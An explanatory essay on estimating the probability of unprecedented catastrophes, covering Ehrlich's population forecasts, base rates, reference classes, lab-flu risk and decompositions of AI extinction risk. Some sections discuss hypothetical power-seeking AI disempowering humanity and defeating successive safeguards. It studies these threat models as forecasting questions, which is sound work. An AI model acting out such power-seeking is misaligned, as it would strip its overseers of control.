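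All three warnings failed as predictions of what would happen. If they are read instead as predictions of what would happen if nobody acted, the ozone warning was right, the famine warning was largely right, and the computer warning was right about many programs but doubtful for society as a whole.

### Harm done by acting on the warning

Ehrlich wanted governments to control population "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) describes how he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. Demsas wrote the article because a tribute in a leading scientific journal had called him a visionary and left this out.

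India did sterilise people by force. From 1975 to 1977, while Indira Gandhi's government had suspended many civil liberties, officials sterilised millions of people, about eight million of them in the peak year, and many had no real choice. China began to limit most couples to one child around 1980. According to Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, health workers' pay in Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted. Mann also says that doctors in Mexico, Peru, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Bolivia sterilised millions of people, often under coercion and in unsafe conditions.

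These policies seem to have achieved little. Smith finds that India's slow decline in fertility did not visibly change after the mass sterilisations. In China, fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. It then did not fall much further for another ten years.

Writers disagree about how much of this Ehrlich caused. Pessimists Archive blames the spread of his ideas for both the Indian and the Chinese policies. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), which is more sympathetic to him, also says that his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. But Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, says that *The Population Bomb* followed a long line of similar books and drew little attention at first. India's national family planning programme began in 1952, before the book appeared.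 Smith adds that *The Limits to Growth*, not *The Population Bomb*, was the influential book in China, and that both governments already knew their people were poor and hard to feed.

It is fair to say that Ehrlich recommended coercion and made it more respectable, but nobody has shown that these governments would have acted differently without him. He is responsible for what he advocated even if it changed nothing. The general fear of overpopulation, which he did much to spread, is more to blame than his book.

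Smith suggests being suspicious of anyone who offers a ready-made solution along with a warning, because a person who understands a problem may know very little about how to solve it. A biologist who could calculate a population's doubling time had no special knowledge of why couples have children. The same caution applies to AI. Pessimists Archive objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by air strike, and argues that even a six-month pause in training would lead to deaths by delaying new drugs. Both objections are about the harm the remedy would do and don't bear on whether the danger is real.

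### How far the case applies to other risks

In this analogy, overpopulation is the source and the outcome is a failed forecast. The forecast failed because people had time to adapt and good reasons to do so. Hunger and high prices showed farmers and governments that something was wrong, and a farmer whose seed did badly one year could try another the next. Ehrlich's failure counts against warnings about AI only to the extent that there is good reason to think people could adapt to dangerous AI in the same way. A confident tone and a steep curve are weak evidence that a warning will fail, because accurate warnings can have both.

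The case for the analogy is fairly good for some AI risks. If criminals start to use AI for fraud or small cyber attacks, victims will notice, and companies can improve their defences after each attack. The case is much weaker for a loss of control that people could not reverse, since they might not get a second attempt. One of Smith's readers pointed out that the fact that technology solved past problems does not guarantee that it will solve different ones.

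Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and gives people a one in ten chance of preventing it. Her estimate of the risk is 9%. After reading about Borlaug, she might decide that she had underrated people's ability to respond and raise their chance of success to 50%. Her estimate then falls to 5%. The history of wheat gives her no reason to change the 10%, because that figure depends on how AI systems behave.

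She can put less trust in anyone who says AI is certain to destroy humanity by a particular year, because that forecaster repeats Ehrlich's mistake of not allowing for how people might respond. A forecaster's own failed predictions are also a reason for less trust. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) discusses an interview in which Ehrlich, fifty years after his book, called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty" within decades. His record is a good reason to doubt him, as the article argues, but it doesn't prove that he was wrong the second time, and it is even weaker evidence against people who fear something else for different reasons.

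## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

The analyst who read about Borlaug's wheat had given an AI catastrophe a 10% chance if nobody intervened. One common way to get such a figure is to find out how often similar events have happened before. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone counts as similar to the one being estimated, and a base rate is the frequency of an outcome within that set. If 300 of the 10,000 drivers in a town had an accident last year, an insurer can start from a base rate of 3% for a new customer there, then adjust it for her age and her car.

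Estimating probability from a base rate seems to fail for an event that has never happened, because the base rate is zero. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but 81 years without use don't show that none ever will.

### Turning a quiet record into a number

Statisticians avoid the zero by starting from a prior. Let p be the unknown chance of the event in each case. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each case that passes without the event makes high values of p less plausible, because the chance of n such cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Weighting each value of p by that chance and taking the average gives an estimate for the next case:

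1/(n + 2)

Another common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and near 1. It suits someone who suspects that this kind of event happens either almost always or almost never. The estimate is then:

0.5/(n + 1)

Both formulas come from one rule. With a Beta(a, b) prior and k events in n cases, the estimate is (a + k)/(a + b + n), as if the analyst had seen a events and b non-events before counting. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

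| Cases without the event | Uniform prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

If each year since 1945 counts as one case, the two priors therefore give a 1.2% or 0.6% chance that a country uses a nuclear weapon in war next year. Their estimates never differ by more than a factor of two, which makes the method look more robust than it is. Both priors start at 50%, which nobody would choose for many hazards. When the record contains no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A prior that averages 1%, such as Beta(0.1, 9.9), gives 0.11% after the same 81 years.

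The estimate also depends on what counts as one case. Counting months instead of years hardly matters, since 972 quiet months give about 0.1% a month, which is still 1.2% a year. But an analyst who thinks the danger comes from crises might count ten since 1945 in which nuclear war was a real possibility. The uniform prior then gives an 8.3% chance of nuclear war in the next crisis. If she expects a crisis about every eight years, as in the past, that is about 1% a year, close to the earlier figure. If she expects one every year, it is about 8% a year. The choice of unit matters most when cases are expected to occur at a different rate than in the past.

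### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

Advanced AI has no track record from which to calculate a base rate, so any base rate has to come from other kinds of events. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates from several kinds of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this. He cites forecasting research in which the best forecasters start from a base rate and then adjust it, and he offers his own figures only as a starting point.

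One of his classes is past inventions. From a timeline of historic inventions, he picked those for which he could tell a plausible story of a catastrophe close to extinction. None has caused such a catastrophe. Using the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, he got a 5% chance of extinction when he counted broad categories of invention and 0.6% when he counted inventions one by one. These results match the table rows above for about 9 categories and 81 inventions. Both estimates use the same history, and no fact about the world determines whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are one threatening invention or two. He treats both figures as upper limits for a starting estimate, since they ignore everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

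His estimates for the first fifty years of superhuman AGI vary far more between classes:

| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Other species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and deaths from defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
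| AI accidents so far | Reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The figures for dominant species rest mainly on the extinctions of large animals after humans reached their part of the world. About half of the large animal species died out, so if the arrival of AGI is like the arrival of humans, the base rate is 50%. But other great apes are also clever by animal standards, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has driven another species extinct. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, the rate is 6.25%, and over 450 species of primate it is 0.11%. The lowest figure is hard to accept, because a superhuman AI would by definition be far more capable than a typical monkey. But the 50% figure rests on a single species,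 which people chose knowing how much damage it had done.

He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. Fifty years after the first humans appeared, they had driven hardly any species to extinction, but an AI might do as much computation in fifty years as all human brains did over tens of thousands, so he averaged the two assumptions. Even so, the share of species that die out is a doubtful guide to the fate of one particular species. Humans live in more environments than giant sloths did, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments.

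The known threats give the lowest numbers, and Freitas-Groff expects them to be too low for AI. Killing everyone by accident is difficult, but a system that pursues goals might do it on purpose or remove anyone who stood in its way. Product defects are even less informative. More than half of car models undergo a recall within fifty years, but by his estimate the chance that a car's owner dies because of a defective part is about 4 in 100 million. These base rates don't show whether a flaw in an AI system would be more like the recall or the death, so the analyst has to decide. None of the curves he fitted to reported deaths from AI accidents passed a statistical test.

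He combined the classes in different ways and put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Part of that spread comes from the choice of average. For the fifty-year figures, the ordinary weighted average across all classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric mean gives each tenfold difference equal weight, so small numbers pull it down sharply. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AGI would control were much higher, between 5% and 60%.

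### The objection that no class fits

The reference class problem is that any single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data do not show which class to use. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. An insurer can narrow the class from all drivers in a town to those of a customer's age who own the same model of car and still have hundreds of examples, but someone estimating the risk from AI runs out of examples as soon as they narrow the class.

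*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. It places events on a scale according to how closely past cases resemble them, with coin tosses at one end. For car accidents, it suggests that changing the data might move an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

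They put extinction from AI well beyond that. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths provide no evidence about either. A sceptic has no reason to accept a base rate drawn from any of these, though it may look like evidence to a policymaker.

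Freitas-Groff addresses a similar complaint, that the two sides of an argument just trade reference classes. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone can reach a 5% chance of extinction using the classes of dominant species or past inventions, but not by treating AI as one more known threat. He also concludes that concern about AI does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and that most of his classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%.

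This reply justifies the exercise, but it doesn't make the probability reliable. The top of his range is about 1,700 times the bottom, and the true figure could lie outside it if every class leaves out the same important feature of AI. An official could still use the classes to identify the disagreement that produces such a wide range. Much of that disagreement is about whether an AI would pursue its own goals against human resistance, as a rival species does and an asteroid does not.

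### The dispute over laboratory-made flu

Accident data do not solve the problem, as virologists and epidemiologists found when they argued about influenza research. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam studies how flu viruses become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people. The danger is that a worker might catch an altered virus and start a pandemic. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate amount of such research would put many lives at risk. That October, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the American health department paused new funding for experiments of this kind.

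Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported most research on dangerous organisms but not the creation of new ones that might cause a pandemic. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, disputed their estimates of the risk. Both sides used the same simple model, multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads. Beard and colleagues report that the two sides' estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of more than ten million.

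Much of the argument was about which laboratories to count. Earlier calculations had used American laboratories' reports from 2004 to 2010 of lost or released "select agents", the dangerous germs and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. Fouchier accepted that these reports had limitations but thought they probably reflected current safety standards. He also wrote that his own staff work in pairs when handling animals, do every experiment inside closed cabinets or isolators, wear protective masks and receive a vaccine matched to the virus. An average laboratory may lack these safeguards.

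In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) agreed that the American reports showed no accidental infections with viruses in those years. But they added that workers in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom had been accidentally infected, and that laboratories around the world usually underreport such infections. They also wrote that a count of zero shows only that the yearly rate per laboratory is between zero and an upper limit, which is three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed.

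Each side had a reasonable case for its class. A laboratory with more safeguards should have fewer accidents, so an average over ordinary laboratories will probably overstate its risk. But very few laboratories have exactly those safeguards, and their short record cannot show that their rate is tiny, so an analyst has to rely on assumptions. Suppose ordinary laboratories have two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, and a better one has three extra safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold. If the safeguards fail independently, its rate is two per million laboratory-years. Confirming that by counting would take about 1.5 million laboratory-years without an infection. If one exhausted technician is likely to neglect all three safeguards on the same day, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher.

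The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, after adopting criteria for deciding which of these experiments to fund.

### What a quiet record rules out

The upper bound that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, 3 divided by the number of cases, applies to any record without an event. If the event has a chance p each year, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the 95% upper bound is about 3.7% a year. If the chance had been higher than that throughout, the probability of 81 years without nuclear use would have been less than 5%.

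A bound of this kind rules out little. The record is consistent with a steady risk of 3.7% a year, which would mean an 85% chance of nuclear use in the next fifty years, but it is also consistent with a risk of almost zero. Freitas-Groff's bounds for his nine categories of threatening invention, which use a stricter threshold of 1%, rule out only extinction rates above 40% per category.

Near misses can narrow the range. Beard and colleagues describe an argument by the risk modeller Gordon Woo, who imagines that asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A century of records would most likely contain no strike, so an analyst might underestimate the risk. But she could also count asteroids that passed close by. A disc five times as wide as the Earth has 25 times its cross-sectional area, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 25 of the asteroids that cross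 the disc should hit the Earth. Ten crossings in a century would imply 0.4 hits, which matches the true rate of 0.4% a year. Nobody has an equivalent geometry for nuclear crises, so a near miss there shows that war was possible but not how probable it was.

The longest record of a catastrophe not occurring is the survival of the human species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. It assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year,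 the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too.

The limit also depends on the choice of class. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found their results consistent with the survival times of other mammals and of extinct human species, and with the frequency of mass extinctions.

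The limit on natural extinction risk covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so humanity's survival through 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence about the risk from nuclear war. In 1962 President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, then even at Kennedy's lower estimate, the extinction risk from that crisis alone would have been more than four times the weakest annual limit on natural extinction. Some natural risks also change with human behaviour. For example, a disease that once stayed in one valley can now spread by air travel. But anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to explain how modern life made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

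An upper bound on a probability is easily mistaken for an estimate, and physicists have publicly made this mistake. Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. If the collider could create them, collisions in space should too, and the strangelets would then destroy stars more often than astronomers observe. One group of physicists used this argument to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called the collider safe.

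Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that the calculation does not estimate the actual risk, which could be zero and probably was. But he thought a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead even if they knew the risk equaled it. With six billion people alive at the time, a chance of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The same group claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk equaled the bound, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

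Kent argued that the bound was no substitute for the strong theoretical arguments that killer strangelets could not exist. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. AI has no comparable theory, and even a few years with a perfect safety record would leave the bound far too high to be reassuring.

### Whether survivors can trust their record

All these calculations use records that survivors compiled, so they might underestimate the risk because of an observation selection effect. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people cannot find traces of catastrophes that would have prevented humans from existing, and called this effect the "anthropic shadow".

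If 100 planets like the early Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant impact, about 50 would be hit. If every planet that escaped produced astronomers, but each planet that was hit had only a 10% chance of ever developing intelligent life, about 55 planets would have astronomers, and only about 5 of those would have a giant crater. Astronomers who pooled their observations from all 55 planets would put the chance of an impact at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

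The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases estimates from the historical record. The disagreement is about whether a person should count her own existence as evidence. For example, an astronomer might find no crater on her planet. Beforehand, she thought it equally likely that the chance of an impact was 50% or 10%. If she takes her existence for granted, she would expect to find no crater in either case, and her credence in the higher figure falls only to 48%. If she also considers that a high chance of impacts would have made her less likely to exist at all, her credence falls to 36%. It would fall to the same figure if impacts had no effect on whether astronomers appear, so she can take the record at face value.

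Russian roulette provides a good intuitive argument for Thomas's side. A man who survives ten rounds has reason to suspect that the gun was empty, even though he would not have been alive to observe the other outcome. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the man existed before the game and could have expected to die, whereas nobody existed beforehand to form expectations about whether humanity would appear.

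The bound on natural extinction does not depend much on who is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated it assuming that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. When that step could happen by chance at any time, the bound rose by less than a factor of two, however rare the step was. If extinction had been very likely, the few species to reach science would have done so quickly, and they would look back on a short history. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore still good evidence that the natural extinction rate is low.

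The bound fails only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then every species that can ask the question will have survived that long, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed schedule implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so other parts of human development could probably also have gone faster.

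Our survival biases the historical record only by excluding events that would have left no observers. People would still be alive to record a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, a laboratory infection, or the use of a single nuclear weapon after 1945. The 81 years without a nuclear attack are therefore almost free of this bias.

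## Dividing credence among competing scenarios

A run of years without an event can be used to estimate the probability of that single event, such as the use of a nuclear weapon next year. An official who worries about advanced AI has to compare several scenarios. AI might never become powerful enough to threaten humanity, it might become that powerful and stay under control, or people might lose control of it. If exactly one of these scenarios will turn out to be true, her credences must add up to 100%.

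Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to three scenarios, exactly one of which will come true. By her own estimates, $50, $40 and $30 are fair prices for three tickets, each of which pays $100 if its scenario comes true. She would pay $120 for all three and get back $100 whichever scenario came true.

The rule applies only if the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap. "Nuclear war" and "AI catastrophe" overlap because an AI system might start a nuclear war, so adding the two credences counts that case twice. An analyst can prevent this by deciding beforehand which heading such a war belongs under, but will find it much harder to be sure that the list covers every possibility.

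### The trouble with equal shares

The principle of indifference gives every scenario an equal share of credence when there is no evidence either way, but the result depends on how the scenarios are divided. If they are "people keep control of AI" and "people lose control of AI", each gets 1/2. But someone could split the first into three: AI never becomes powerful, governments ban powerful AI, or powerful AI does what people want. Each of the four scenarios then gets 1/4, so the credence in losing control has halved, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Splitting "people lose control of AI" into three instead would raise it to 3/4. Freitas-Groff had the same problem when he counted past inventions.

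Equal shares work for a die because its faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that there are six. For scenarios, dividing credence in stages is a partial solution. If "people keep control" gets 1/2, its three versions get 1/6 each, and the credence in losing control stays at 1/2 however many versions someone thinks of. This keeps the credences consistent, but the 1/2 is itself an equal share, which only evidence about AI could justify.

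### How a list of scenarios changes belief

People are also bad at keeping their credences consistent across different descriptions of the same possibilities. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second cannot be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2% for any flood.

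Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a congress in 1982. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group gave a 0.47% chance to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The invasion provides a reason for the suspension, which makes the story easier to believe, but each added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

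People also assign too little probability to scenarios left off a list. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the engine, and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under that last branch. Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

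Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. People attach a probability to a description of an event, not to the event itself, and what matters is how much evidence the description brings to mind. If that evidence, or support, is s(A) for one description and s(B) for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description of an event into parts usually raises the total probability people give it, because the parts remind them of cases they had not considered. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes at 58%. Students who judged the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

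Listing scenarios separately could easily change an estimate of catastrophic risk in the same way. Suppose a reader assigns a support of 1 to "AI catastrophe" and 9 to "no catastrophe", which gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She then reads a report that describes an engineered virus, an automated war and an AI takeover, and assigns them supports of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The total for catastrophe is now 3, and her estimate rises to 25%. A report that described three ways of avoiding disaster could lower it just as easily. One check is to give two groups of experts lists that divide the possibilities differently. If their totals for catastrophe differ widely, the estimates depend too much on the list.

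### Six conditions for a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) asked whether AI systems that seek power in unintended ways would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He identified six conditions this would require and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
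| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power grows until humanity has permanently lost its own | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5% and later raised it to about 10%. The table lets a reader replace any number she disagrees with.

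### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

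AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If every story has a 10% chance of coming true, the probability of destruction is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 50% each it is 0.5^4, or about 6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Chances between 5% and 25% for each story give a risk between 32% and 81%.

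Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, because every story has a serious obstacle. For example, companies are putting a lot of talent and money into AI, and a ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who all stand to gain from breaking it. Even someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must think there is at least a 75% chance that one of the others works if those two fail, to keep the risk at or below 5%, and they consider this a strong commitment. But a person who gives the third story 50%, and the fourth 50% if the third fails, already reaches 75%, and neither figure sounds extreme.

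Carlsmith's 5% and the 6% from four even chances are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070. The survival stories cover a few thousand years, and their definition of "destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

The two methods also treat unlisted possibilities in opposite ways. Carlsmith's product leaves out any future in which one of his conditions fails, even one where terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophe. Under the survival-story method, a future counts as destruction if all four stories fail, even if something else would have saved humanity. Cappelen and colleagues accept this and suggest adding a story to cover all other ways humanity could survive. If this fifth story had a 20% chance, the 66% estimate of destruction would fall to 52%, and the 6% estimate to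 5%.

They also argue that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising disaster scenarios. Making sceptics state their assumptions is useful. But a failure to explain how humanity will survive is weak evidence that it won't, since people in the 1960s could not have described all the changes that would prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted.

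### Whether long chains understate the risk

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected that multiplying the probabilities of many conditions biases the result downwards. One reason is that people are reluctant to give probabilities far from 50%, and six conditions at 50% each give 1.6% regardless of the subject.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. A single result cannot refute a 2% forecast, but the method could have set the chances for later stages too low. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

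Conditions for an AI catastrophe may be linked in the same way. Suppose two of them each have a 40% chance overall, but the second has an 80% chance if the first holds. The chance of both is 32%, but multiplying 40% by 40% as if they were independent would give 16%. Estimates based on survival stories can also go wrong this way, because a system that defeats one safeguard may be good at defeating the next.

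An estimate can also be too low because it omits some routes to catastrophe. If a second, independent route had a 5% chance, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Soares argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival required six things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 98.4%.

Multiplying credences is correct even for linked conditions, as long as each credence assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A critic who thinks people forget to make that assumption can raise the later credences, and one who thinks a route to catastrophe is missing can add it with its own credence. Carlsmith's 5% was not meant to cover every danger from AI, so quoting it as the total risk is a mistake.

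One survey gives some evidence of how large the bias is. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a six-step version of Carlsmith's conditions, which assumed someone had invented AGI. They also estimated the chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe directly. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the product of the average answers to the six steps was 18.7%, about a fifth lower. For the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the direct estimate was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%, about a quarter lower. The true bias could be larger, since the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers agree.

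Splitting a risk estimate into a chain of steps is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a final number. In Bates's survey, the largest difference was over whether AI systems that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. The average answer was 57% among all respondents and 76% among experts, and this step accounts for more than half of the gap between their final estimates. The two groups nearly agreed about how hard it is to build safe AI, so arguing more about that would not bring them much closer.

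### When the factors are uncertain

Each probability in a chain is uncertain, and Bates explains why errors in different directions don't cancel out. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%. If one step is really 10%, the product falls below 1%, and no other single step can make up for this, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of each of two conditions is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as if she had used 50% for each condition, but their median is only 9%. With six such conditions the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%, so the mean is more than 20 times the median.

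Bates applied this idea to his survey by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplying the six answers, and repeating this 5,000 times. The median result was just under 3%, and the mean was just under 10%. About 5% of the simulations gave a risk of 50% or more. The 18.7% figure is higher than the mean because it uses averages of odds, which give more weight to answers near 100%.

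His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which low values pull down sharply, rather than the arithmetic mean or the median. If the simulations represent possible worlds, 1.6% cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. Calculating an expected loss requires the arithmetic mean.

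The spread still matters for deciding what to investigate. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the mean is 10%, but research that showed which it was could save a great deal of money or persuade a government to act. Bates concludes that people should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. He thinks the most informative step to study is whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, which is where his experts differed from the others.

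His results also depend on mixing answers from different people. Suppose one respondent answers 10% to both of two questions and another answers 90% to both. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Picking each answer at random from either person lowers the mean to 25%, because it creates imaginary respondents who are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the other. A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When Bates repeated the analysis without outliers, the 1.6% figure rose to about 7%.

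### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Credences in a list of scenarios should add up to 100% only if the list includes a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true. In 1900 hardly any official would have listed nuclear war or AI, two of the six hazards in RAND's assessment. An unlisted hazard may also already exist. When chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, refrigerators had been adding to the danger for decades.

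Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His examples include the nineteenth-century theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too.

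His critics answer that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments, so they should miss less. This is reasonable for a mature science such as chemistry, where thousands of people have looked for rival theories and tested them. But few people have searched for ways that AI might cause or avoid a catastrophe, and they cannot test most of what they find.

It is difficult to assign a probability to the catch-all because global catastrophes are too rare for analysts to estimate it from past events. When there are enough similar events on record, an analyst can use a method that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. She divides the number of kinds of event that have happened exactly once by the total number of events. If 8 of a shipping insurer's 50 accidents were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next accident will be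 of a new kind is about 16%.

Updating the catch-all is even harder. Suppose an analyst gives her listed scenarios 90% and the catch-all 10%, then observes something that had only a 1% chance under every listed scenario. If it also had a 1% chance under the catch-all, her credences should stay the same. If it had a 20% chance, the catch-all should rise to 69%. But nobody can say how likely an observation is under a hypothesis whose contents are unknown. The surprise is a good reason to look for new scenarios, but she cannot work out from it how much credence to move.

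### Dark speculation

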